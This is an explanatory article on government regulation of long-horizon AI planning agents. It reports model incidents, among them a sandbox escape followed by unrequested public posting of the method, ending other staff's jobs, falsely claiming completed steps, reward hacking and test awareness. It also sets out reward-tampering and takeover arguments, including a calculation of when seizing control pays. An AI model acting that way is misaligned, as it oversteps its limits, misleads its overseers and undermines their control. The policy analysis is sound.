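# Government regulation of long-horizon AI planning systems and the information gap between regulators and developers

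## Planning agents and what governments know about them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, in software or in the physical world, as well as answering questions. Since 2023, scientists, legislators and some AI companies have asked governments to regulate agents that can choose and carry out long chains of actions towards a goal. An early obstacle to writing rules is that regulators get most of what they know about these systems from the companies that build them. The most capable systems come from a few frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The information gap is the difference between what such a company knows about its models and what a regulator knows about them.

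### From answering to acting

A chatbot asked how to arrange a reunion for thirty relatives gives a page of advice and stops. An agent with an email account, a web browser and a payment card can arrange the reunion itself. It writes to the relatives, waits for replies, compares dates, looks for a house to rent, pays a deposit, and starts again if the owner cancels. Both may run on the same large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more text. The agent differs because it runs in a loop, in which software passes the model's output to tools, the tools carry out the action, and the result goes back to the model to inform its next choice.

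*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formally distinguishes text, which leaves the world unchanged, from actions, which fetch new information or change something. An agent also has only a partial view of its surroundings. For example, it can't know whether an uncle is free in June until he replies.

Developers train models to act in this way partly through reinforcement learning. The model tries something, a scoring procedure returns a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model so that behaviour with higher scores becomes more likely. In the older use of the method on language models, one prompt led to one response and one score, and the episode was over. For agents, Zhang and colleagues describe a reward that arrives when the task is complete, sometimes with smaller rewards for progress on the way. In the reunion, the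 large reward might come when all thirty people have a bed within the budget, and a small one with each confirmed reply. Training then tries to make this total as large as possible on average:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} R_t$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A reward forty steps away counts for about 1.5% of its full value when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and about 67% when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

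An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead it considers consequences when choosing an action. Suppose an agent is booking a house for a family gathering, and the cheapest one requires a nonrefundable deposit. With a short horizon, the agent pays at once because the price is low. With a longer horizon, it first writes to the relatives to confirm the date, since a wrong date would mean losing the deposit three weeks later. Long horizons make agents useful, but they also give agents a reason to take steps that help only later, such as obtaining a higher spending limit. Some scientists fear that avoiding human correction could become one of those steps.

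The developer chooses the reward and the discount factor, but the finished model is not labelled with its planning horizon, so people outside the company have to infer it from the model's behaviour. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses the similar term "time horizon" for a different measure, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

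By late 2026 agents could work for days at a stretch. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that an Anthropic engineer asked the company's Claude Fable 5.2 for a prototype operating system. Starting from an empty folder, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points above Fable 5.2 on a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes using two sentences to tell Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of the owner's time a month. The model screened 22 ideas, chose a service that tells equipment sales reps about coming park and water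 projects, and read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments for the first issues. Mollick still found important areas in which the model falls well behind people.

### One model from training to release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model is a good case to follow because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers its testing in more than 240 pages, also describes the weeks before the announcement, though this account is the company's own.

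Early in training, Anthropic could see that the model was likely to have very strong general capabilities. Its monitoring also found some reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. No federal rule required the company to tell the US government any of this. According to Just Security, California and New York are the only US jurisdictions with enforceable obligations for frontier developers, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

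Officials cannot easily learn about a model on their own while it remains inside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a released product generates user reports, outside research and press coverage whether or not its maker cooperates, while an internal model generates none of these. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with drug companies, which must submit trial protocols to the regulator before testing.

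Anthropic then tested the model internally. It had let staff use versions of earlier models as soon as routine evaluations during training suggested they were ready, but it kept this one out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while staff ran roughly a dozen assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real requests from the company's programmers and tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which it refused to do. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but the model sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not. By default, a government is not told the result of such a review or that it took place.

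On 24 February Anthropic opened the model to its staff. This was internal deployment, which means a developer using a model within the company, often before or without public release. Unlike in testing, the model does real work, often with wider permissions than any customer would get. Kwon and Casper mention write access to experimental code and the ability to launch training runs. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) would count any model that does such privileged work as internally deployed, even if it is also on sale, because the public and internal versions may run under quite different conditions.

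Anthropic later found problems that the 24-hour review had missed. It recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one test, the model was told to break out of a sealed computer and send the researcher a message. It did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. When another researcher asked it to end a single evaluation job, it ended all similar jobs that other staff were running. Anthropic concedes that it did not know the level of risk when it first deployed these versions. The problems arose in long sessions on networked computers, which its automated tests did not imitate well. The company believes that the model was trying to finish its tasks by unwanted means, with no hidden goal, and that the final version is greatly improved.

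California's law requires large frontier developers to send the state a confidential quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, puts the internal use of Mythos Preview before its announcement at six weeks or more. Six weeks can fall entirely between two quarterly summaries, so the state might not receive a summary covering that use before the model is announced.

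In April, Anthropic released Mythos only to selected partners, who were to use it to find and fix security flaws. It had also given the model to outside testers, including government organisations, but its account of that testing gives no dates. Before the announcement, Anthropic briefed the Commerce Department, senior officials and CISA, the US cyber defence agency, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, and the National Security Agency obtained access. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA still lacked access two weeks after the announcement, while some other agencies were using the model. The chief information officers of federal agencies received briefings on 7 and 8 May, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026), and a House committee received one in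 mid-May. Parts of the government therefore knew a good deal about the model, some of them early, but no general rule determined which parts were informed or when.

### What the information gap consists of

Developers withhold some facts about their models. *Behold Mythos!* lists what Anthropic left undisclosed when it released the successor models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026: their size, architecture, training data and training methods. The training methods matter most for a planning agent because they include the reward. System cards report test results, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* notes that there can be little detail on how companies reached those results. Charnock and colleagues list what they think outsiders should learn about internal models, including how long a model runs without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days) and what share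 of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews.

Companies have reasons to withhold information, since competitors could copy a workflow and attackers who know how a safeguard works can look for ways around it. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the public summaries and regulators the details through secure channels. This only works if regulators have the right to ask for those details. Kwon and Casper see a circular problem, because an agency may demand documents only from companies and systems that the law covers, but it often needs those documents to find out whether the law covers them.

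Regulators can also receive information too late for it to be useful. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February, with new training and new tools. Each change looks minor, so none triggers a duty to report, and by March the assessment no longer describes the system. Tests just before release can also come too late. METR argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that such tests do nothing to catch misbehaviour during training or internal use, and the Mythos incidents a year later support this argument.

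The hardest part of the information gap to close involves facts that a government has but lacks the skill or equipment to check. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) offers a precedent from banking. The Basel II rules made large banks disclose their internal risk models, but regulators could not judge whether those models did what the banks claimed, and the consequences became visible in 2008. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues more generally that disclosure can in principle remove secrecy but does not fix an overseer's own lack of capacity. The European Commission has tried to add capacity by hiring outside specialists, including METR, to help its regulators spot models that evade human oversight, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026).

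However, even skilled officials are limited by their access to a model. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview and found signs of this awareness in about 29% of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. An official who sees only the model's written answers cannot repeat that measurement.

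A government that relies on a company's announcements may overrate a model as easily as underrate it. The Next Web reports that Stanislav Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a software bug that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery.

There is evidence that governments can do this work when companies give them access. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their safety filters. The testers found several ways to defeat the filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them.

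### Four questions for any measure

To judge how far a law, a proposal or a testing programme narrows the information gap, one can ask what the government sees and when, who checks that information, what the government can stop, and whether the measure addresses planning or only the size of a model and its misuse.

Developers usually check their own systems and invite outside evaluators if they wish. NPR found in September 2026 that no law required developers to use them.

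A government's power to stop a model is separate from its knowledge of that model. The laws of California and New York require disclosure but do not let regulators halt a deployment, according to Just Security. In June 2026, however, the US government restricted the availability of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI, at the administration's request, initially limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (Fortune, 2026). RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the instruments as an executive order on "voluntary" early access for the government, followed by an export control directive. Governments can evidently intervene at release, and in this case the US government used national security and trade tools to do so.

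Rules can easily leave out planning, because size and misuse are simpler to define. A regulator can count training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and can list the kinds of help a model must refuse. Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, went on general release on 9 June with safeguards against misuse. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that these safeguards pass certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. They examine what the user asks for, but the researcher who asked an early version of Mythos Preview to end one evaluation job had made a harmless request, and the damage came from the steps the model chose.

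## The 2024 proposal to ban planning agents that cannot be safely tested

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt et al., 2024), a three-page article published in *Science* in April 2024, proposed that governments ban the building of sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly control the resources needed to build them. No one had yet built a dangerous agent of this kind. Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who are computer scientists, and Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield, who work on law, argued that such an agent would have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control, and that testing would probably not uncover this.

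A long-term planning agent, or LTPA, is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy Podcast in September 2024 that reinforcement learning agents with long horizons are the central example in current research. The definition concerns how an agent chooses plans, whatever its goal. The agent that arranged a family reunion would count as an LTPA if its developer had trained it to pick whichever plan earned the most reward by the end of the whole task. It would still be legal, because the ban covers only LTPAs that could escape human control and take over infrastructure, and an agent that books holiday houses is far from capable of that.

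### How an agent could come to tamper with its reward

The proposal draws on a more technical argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022), which analysed an idealised agent that must learn its goal from what it observes. When people send such an agent a large reward, they mean that something in the world is satisfactory. The agent may instead conclude that the sending of the reward satisfied them, and no observation can prove this conclusion wrong.

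In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the problem with an imaginary box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, software reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. After a while, two explanations fit the agent's experience equally well. Either the reward equals the number on the box, or it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test this by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera, and the reward will match the paper. An agent that maximizes reward then has no reason to make the world better. It only has to show the camera a paper with a 1 on it and make sure nobody takes the paper away.

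The box is meant to rule out a common explanation for such failures, that designers describe their goals badly. The agent still goes wrong even when the measure is perfect, because any reward has to reach it through some physical channel. Cohen therefore dislikes the term "specification gaming", which suggests that describing the goal more carefully would have prevented the failure.

The argument needs six assumptions, and for most of them Cohen can describe an agent that breaks them.

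| Assumption | An agent for which it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | One with a narrow task that it can do well without working out its goal as it goes |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and gathers information that is worth the cost | A deliberately pessimistic agent, which expects the worst of untried actions |
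| It does not dismiss the "camera" explanation from the start | A chess program, for which "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a theory about computers on planet Earth |
| Experiments that separate the two explanations are cheap | One that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Some available course of action would give it lasting control over its reward | One sealed in a room together with its human operator |
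| It can beat less capable opponents whenever winning is possible | One that is not much more capable than the people trying to stop it |

The interviewers pressed Cohen on how an agent would get from taping a number over a camera to taking over infrastructure. Cohen answered that people would notice the tape and switch the agent off, which would end its rewards. The agent would therefore have reason to tamper only if it could also stop people from interfering. If it succeeded, some small risk to its reward, such as a comet strike, would always remain, and the agent could always use more energy to reduce that risk. Its objective includes no penalty for using energy. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the three authors conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for activities such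 as growing food.

The argument concerns agents much more advanced than those that existed in 2022, and Cohen thought it possible, though unlikely, that they were still 80 years away. Its conclusion applies to any agent that meets the assumptions and is not a prediction that anyone will build one. Someone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to explain which assumption would fail and why it would keep failing as developers improve their agents.

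### When seizing control pays

A small calculation shows why the proposal singles out long horizons. The numbers are invented. Suppose an agent earns 0.7 reward for every step in which it obeys. It could instead spend 8 steps, without reward, on an attempt to seize control of the reward channel. With probability $p$ the attempt succeeds and the agent earns the maximum of 1 on every later step. If the attempt fails, people shut the agent down and it earns nothing more. Over a horizon of $T$ steps, obeying earns $0.7T$ and seizing control earns $p(T-8)$ on average, so seizing control pays when

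$$p > \frac{0.7\,T}{T-8}$$

Over 10 steps the right-hand side is 3.5. No probability is that high, so seizing control isn't worthwhile even for an agent certain to succeed. It first becomes worthwhile at 27 steps, and only for an agent that is almost sure of success. The required chance of success falls to about 76% over 100 steps and about 70.6% over 1,000 steps. It never falls below 70%, because an agent that obeys already gets 70% of the maximum.

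A developer can also shorten the horizon by lowering the discount factor $\gamma$. If the agent works without a fixed end, the condition for rebelling becomes $p > 0.7/\gamma^{8}$. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the right-hand side is about 1.63, so the agent always obeys. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, it is about 0.76. People outside the company cannot see this training setting, which determines whether the agent ever has a reason to rebel.

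The result also depends on how much reward people give the agent for obeying. If they cut that reward to 0.1 per step, an agent with a horizon of 1,000 steps needs only a 10% chance of success. Cohen and colleagues likewise warn in *Science* that withholding reward from an advanced agent gives it a strong incentive to take humans out of the loop.

The probability $p$ is the agent's own estimate, and it can change. An agent with a horizon of 1,000 steps that puts its chances at 50% will obey at every step, so it will look exactly like an agent that would never rebel. If a new tool or wider permissions raise the estimate to 80%, it will stop obeying, even though its goal and training have not changed.

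### The testing dilemma

Regulators usually find out whether a product is dangerous by having someone test it. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a statement from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked, asks how testers could learn whether a system would bypass human control without giving it the chance to do so. A test that offers a real chance may cause the disaster, while an agent that notices the chance is fake has a reason to behave well, since it will be deployed only if it passes.

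A milder version of the first danger has already occurred. During a test, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview broke out of a sealed computer and then posted its method online. The test gave Anthropic useful information but also had effects outside the laboratory.

Testers can try to make the fake opportunity convincing, and Cohen expects this to work for a time. An agent that believes it is acting in the real world may try to escape from a simulation, and its developer can then shut it down. However, the method fails as soon as an agent recognises the test, and testers cannot predict when that will happen from results with earlier agents. Cohen imagines hundreds of papers, over several years, showing that the technique works on the most advanced agents of the day, and considers all of them irrelevant to an agent that can recognise a test. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated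 Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, adds that even an agent that cannot recognise the test could pass it by behaving harmlessly until a set date by which its developer will have released it.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, and possibly to behave differently as a result. The *Science* article described it as a problem for future agents. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside researchers reported it in models already in use. They found that leading models can often distinguish tests from ordinary work, and that some behave better when they do. Anthropic reported it in Mythos Preview. These findings support the dilemma's premise that models can recognise tests, but they do not establish its other premise, that a model would use this ability to hide a plan to escape. Mythos Preview misbehaved in front of researchers several times,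 which a model determined to pass its tests would have avoided.

Safety tests also have a simpler weakness. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, quotes the *International AI Safety Report 2025* on an "evaluation gap", meaning that methods for assessing the risks of general-purpose AI are still immature. Harder tests and more money can narrow that gap, but they would help much less with an agent that behaves well because it knows it is being tested.

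Some developers hoped to get round the problem by having AI systems supervise one another. OpenAI's "superalignment" team worked on having weaker systems give feedback to stronger ones, in steps small enough that no supervisor is far behind the system it watches. Cohen thinks this cannot control reinforcement learning agents. An agent that seized the reward channel could also give its supervisors the maximum reward in return for doing nothing, and people could not offer them more. Cohen sees no such problem if the supervisors are systems that imitate humans, because a chain of such systems would behave much like an ordinary organisation of people.

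### What the law would contain

If nobody can test a finished agent, the law has to apply before anyone builds it. In the podcast interview, Cohen described how such a law could work. Legislators would define an LTPA in the statute. Experts would list the dangerous capabilities that would indicate an agent could escape human control and take over infrastructure. They would then estimate the resources and kind of training needed to produce an agent with those capabilities. Building an LTPA above that threshold would be illegal.

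The *Science* article by Cohen and colleagues also proposes mandatory reporting and controls on production, according to its abstract, so that a government could learn of an unlawful project while it is under way. Officials would get information much earlier than they would from a test before release. They could also stop a model during development, which goes further than the power to restrict a model's sale that the US government used in June 2026.

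Cohen suggests measuring resources by training compute, as the US government had already done in a 2023 reporting rule, but calls the measure crude. Its main use is to exempt systems too small to be dangerous. When asked for a threshold, Cohen first mentioned a number of operations with an exponent in the twenties, then said that it might be in the thirties. A threshold of $10^{30}$ is 100,000 times higher than one of $10^{25}$, so the choice would decide whether the law applied to many companies or to none.

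Pure imitations of humans would be exempt. Predicting what a person will write next may take more intelligence than the person has, but the output is still something the person might have written, and it advances a goal about as well as that person could. Cohen accepts that the exemption has a weak point, because someone might retrain a strong imitator towards an objective and unlock abilities that the imitation had never displayed. A regulator would therefore also have to monitor a model's later training.

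The definition would exclude systems with short horizons. Cohen has designed one called Boxed Myopic AI, which works in episodes and tries to maximize only the reward within the current episode. An operator sits with it in a sealed room, asks it questions and rewards good answers. To leave, the operator presses a button that ends the episode before the door opens. The agent may accurately predict how its answers will affect the outside world, but those effects come too late to change its reward. It can still learn from all its earlier episodes, because how much past experience an agent uses is separate from how far ahead it seeks reward.

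This safety limits the agent's usefulness, because everything it produces has to pass through one person in a closed room. That rules out most of the work companies now sell agents to do. A time limit without the room is less secure. As Cohen points out in the interview with Hear This Idea, an agent that plans for the next hour might find a way to break the clock so that the hour never ends. The limit then has to be shorter than the time it takes to break the clock, which may be much shorter than the time it takes to seize control of infrastructure.

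A national ban would leave developers free to work in other countries. Cohen suggests that the United States could restrict those countries' access to the necessary resources, or sign treaties with them to adopt similar rules and verify each other's compliance. As smaller steps in the meantime, Cohen mentions export controls on hardware and more openness about companies' safety tests, by law if necessary. Legislators should relax the ban once scientists can show that a capable LTPA is safe.

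The proposal addresses planning directly, which few rules do. Cohen contrasted it with SB 1047, a bill then awaiting a decision by California's governor, which dealt with AI systems that cause mass casualties or half a billion dollars in damage. Cohen thought the bill was hardly about loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

However, a rule about planning relies on facts that are hard to see from outside. The definition depends on what an algorithm is "designed" to do, and the evidence for that is the reward, the discount factor and the training methods, which companies keep to themselves. A government can estimate a company's computing power from its purchases of chips and electricity, but it cannot tell from these whether the company used that power to imitate people or to train a planner. To enforce the ban, inspectors would need access to training code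 and records, and the skill to understand them. Otherwise the developer would in practice decide whether its own model fell under the law.

### Harmless planners and an uncertain line

The definition covers systems that would do no harm, as Cohen acknowledges. Cohen thinks some possible LTPAs would be "not only benign but magnificent", but nobody knows how to build such a system on purpose or how to recognise one once it is built. Cohen expects the law to stop some projects that would have turned out well, and thinks the way to reduce that number is to research which agents would escape if given the chance.

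How disruptive the ban would be depends on how many useful products are long-term planning agents (LTPAs), and that has changed since 2024. Cohen then described chatbots as an "unholy hybrid". They were technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones that got most of their ability from imitating human text. Developers have since trained models with rewards for completing whole tasks, and by late 2026 an agent could work on an operating system for eight days. Such a model no longer purely imitates people, so the exemption for imitators would probably not cover it. It would then be legal only because its capabilities were still below the proposal's threshold.

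Nobody knows where the law should draw that line. A line set too low would ban valuable agents that could never have escaped, while the first agent to cross a line set too high may already be able to resist enforcement. Cohen is not optimistic that anyone can draw a tight boundary, and argues that governments should not wait for one. This argument is persuasive to the extent that setting the line too high would do more harm than setting it too low. A company that loses a product can build another, but people who lose control of their infrastructure may not be able to regain it. The argument is less persuasive to someone who thinks dangerous LTPAs are many decades away, since the ban's harms would begin at once. Cohen conceded that the proposal might not be politically feasible and might need more careful academic scrutiny before any law based on it could be sufficient. The idea of a ban reached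 Congress in 2026 as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

### Do trained models want reward?

Another objection to the 2022 argument comes from Alex Turner, a researcher who also worries about AI risk. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner denies that reinforcement learning generally produces agents that pursue reward. In Turner's account, reward is a training event that strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is processing rubbish and bins at those moments, so training strengthens its tendency to look for rubbish and bin it. If the robot later learns that the button exists, it has no particular reason to seize the button, because training never strengthened thoughts about it.

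Turner argues that when training selects agents that earn a lot of reward, it favours everything that goes along with reward. This is a reply to the natural objection that the agents best at earning reward will be those that aim for it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for agents that pursue reward, agents that pursue the goal and agents that pursue red objects. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet most people do not make that their aim in life.

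Turner limits the claim in two ways. In a note added in 2023, Turner says the essay addresses model-free policy gradients, a common family of training methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly without having it plan with an explicit model of the world. Turner also agrees that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition, would kill everyone and then hold its reward at the maximum, but does not believe real training leads towards anything like AIXI.

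Cohen answers with a different kind of task, in which an agent plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 rounds of each. In the first rounds, the agent cannot know what counts as success, so it has to try things, watch the score, work out what raises it and then do more of that. An agent that does this well is treating an observation as evidence about its goal, and it could interfere with that observation. It acts the same way whether one describes it as wanting reward or wanting to win. Cohen also finds it hard to believe that an agent could collect reward far better than any human without trying to.

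Cohen regards evolution as a slow and clumsy training process. It works only through lives that people have actually lived, and sperm banks have not existed long enough to affect human instincts. A training algorithm with a model of the world can invent situations that have never occurred and correct the agent's behaviour before it encounters them. Cohen therefore expects better algorithms to narrow the gap between what training rewards and what the agent pursues.

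Much of the disagreement is about whether an agent must keep learning what its goal is while it works. Turner's robot learned its habits in training and then acts on them. Cohen's game player has to learn its goal from the world every time, and Cohen believes that much economically valuable work requires this. Current models have some of both. As Cohen notes, ChatGPT's users cannot enter rewards, but an assistant can learn what its user wants during a conversation. It also observes the user's approval, which it could try to obtain by other means.

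Recent cases of reward hacking do not settle whether models pursue reward. A coding model that cheats to pass its tests looks like it is pursuing reward, but in a later forum comment, posted as TurnTrout, Turner says it is optimising for passing the tests, which is different from reward itself.

The objection weakens the 2022 argument more than it weakens the case for the proposed law. If Turner is right, an agent that seizes the reward channel is one possibility among many, and Cohen's confident forecast for advanced agents loses much of its support. But the law concerns agents that plan far ahead for any goal, and a robot whose only goal is to tidy up could also have reasons to resist people. Turner's essay quotes the researcher Quintin Pope, who thinks an AI would probably want control of the reward button to keep its values from changing in ways it would not endorse. An AI that protected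 its values this way would also be protecting them from its developer's corrections.

### Bengio's alternative without agents

A ban is easier to accept if developers have an alternative to build. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a February 2025 paper by Bengio, Cohen and other colleagues, proposes one called Scientist AI. It would have no goals in the world and take no actions in it. One part would form theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. When several theories fit the evidence, the system should report the uncertainty rather than commit to one of them. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

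The Scientist AI is intended for use in scientific research, including research on AI safety. It could also act as a guardrail for ordinary agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high. Bribes would not influence the Scientist AI because it does not seek reward, so it avoids one weakness that Cohen saw in AI supervisors. The guardrail depends on accurate estimates, which are hardest to obtain for the new and complicated plans that a very capable agent might produce.

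A Scientist AI would not be a long-term planning agent (LTPA), because it does not choose plans to serve a goal. But a company could make it part of one by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some aim and passing the answers to software that carries them out. Under a law like the one in the *Science* proposal, a regulator would therefore have to examine the software around the model as well as how its developer trained it.

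## The call for governments to see inside AI development

A regulator enforcing a ban on long-term planning agents would depend on developers for the training records that show which models are planners. The wider call for governments to get such knowledge themselves is older than the proposed ban, and four of the ban's five proponents (all except Cohen) also contributed to papers making that call. Government insight means knowledge of AI capabilities and risks that a government obtains or checks for itself.

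### Three proposals for government insight

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic observed that AI kept catching governments off guard, even though researchers had worked on facial recognition and convincing fake videos for years before these technologies spread. Officials often learned about AI by convening experts, which Whittlestone and Clark thought was too slow and irregular. They wanted governments to track AI continuously, as they track inflation and road traffic.

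The US standards agency, NIST, had already shown that a government could do technical work of this kind. In 2019 it tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant differences in how well they worked for different demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark suggested running such tests continuously, so that officials would notice when a product broke a standard and companies would have a reason to fix it. Governments would analyse products on sale without seeing companies' internal information, so they would learn no more than an ordinary customer could.

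That limit suits a face recognition system, which does one thing that a tester can measure. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, argued that large general-purpose models are different because nobody can test everything they might do. Dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly during training, or after release when users give the model new tools. Even before release, thieves could steal a model, and its developer may be using it. Anderljung and colleagues, who included Whittlestone and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, therefore wanted oversight to begin during development. They suggested disclosure by companies (voluntary or required by law), audits against safety standards, and protection for employees who report dangers to the authorities. Developers might also need a licence to train the riskiest models, much as American laboratories must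 register with the government before they handle certain pathogens.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) presented many of these options as demands. It circulated in 2023 and appeared in *Science* in May 2024, a month after the proposed ban. Its 25 authors worried about AI systems that pursue goals on their own, and thought existing governance plans barely addressed such systems. They named long-term planning among the abilities that testers need better methods to measure.

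Their most far-reaching demand is that developers give external auditors on-site, "white-box" and fine-tuning access from the start of a model's development. An auditor with white-box access can examine what happens inside a model as well as its answers. Anthropic used this kind of access to find that Mythos Preview often recognised its tests. Fine-tuning access lets an auditor train the model further, which can bring out abilities the model does not show in ordinary use.

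| Measure | Whittlestone and Clark | Anderljung and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | None | Registration and reporting for frontier development | Key facts about frontier models and their data, throughout their life |
| Incident reports | National monitoring of harm from AI | Possible duty to report serious accidents | Mandatory |
| Whistleblower protection | None | Yes | Mandatory |
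| Monitoring of training | Tracking who controls computing power, data and talent | Disclosure about development, possibly a licence to train | Monitoring of model development and supercomputer use |
| Access to models | Products on sale, on a customer's terms | Audits and possible site inspections | On-site, white-box and fine-tuning access for external auditors |

Some of these measures work only after something has gone wrong. Kwon and Casper point out that incident reports cover failures but not the ordinary operations that led to them. Whistleblower protection, which California has since given to some employees, helps only if an insider notices a problem, realizes it matters to a regulator and is willing to risk their career. To learn about a dangerous planning agent before it causes harm, a government would need to monitor training or have access to the model.

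The demands have changed little since. *The Closing Window* (2026) again calls for mandatory reporting and whistleblower protection, and adds that governments should track companies' hardware stocks and their progress in automating AI research.

### The argument in four steps

Developers know more about their models than anyone else does, but their interests influence what they publish. They may use their strongest models for important work before the public or the government hears of them. Regulators who know little about a technology tend to defer to the companies they supervise and may end up serving the industry.

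Developers don't know everything about their own systems, though hardly anyone disputes that they know the most. For example, users discovered for themselves that language models give better answers when told to reason step by step, as Anderljung and colleagues note. So even if a developer told the government everything it knew, the government would still not know everything about the system. This is a reason for governments to ask for auditors who can run their own tests, as well as reports from developers.

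### What companies publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power, risk tests and the use of the finished model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed the least about their training data, their training compute and how people use their models.

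Part of the fall comes from a stricter test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) tightened the criteria for several indicators and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. But some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously released. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

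Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. The index's history fits this explanation. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, when the researchers began asking companies to submit reports. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which they evidently could have done earlier. IBM's score shows that near-complete disclosure is possible, at least for a company that sells mainly to other businesses.

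*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agent products that can break a broad goal into steps, make at least three tool calls in a row unaided, and change things on a computer. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public sources, and at least one other researcher reviewed every entry. The companies then had four weeks to correct the results, but only four developers sent substantive comments.

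Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, making 240 safety fields across the 30 agents. The team found no public information for 135 of them, or 56%. It found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and nothing about outside testing for 23. In the first edition, *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) had already found that developers say plenty about what their agents can do and little about safety.

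The existing safety reports mostly describe the underlying model. Only four of the 30 agents had a report on the agent itself, though Staufer and colleagues stress that an agent's riskiest behaviour also depends on its planning, tools and memory. Comet, a web browser from Perplexity that carries out tasks for its user, is at the top of the index's autonomy scale and doesn't ask for approval once it has started a task. The team found no safety evaluation or outside test of Comet.

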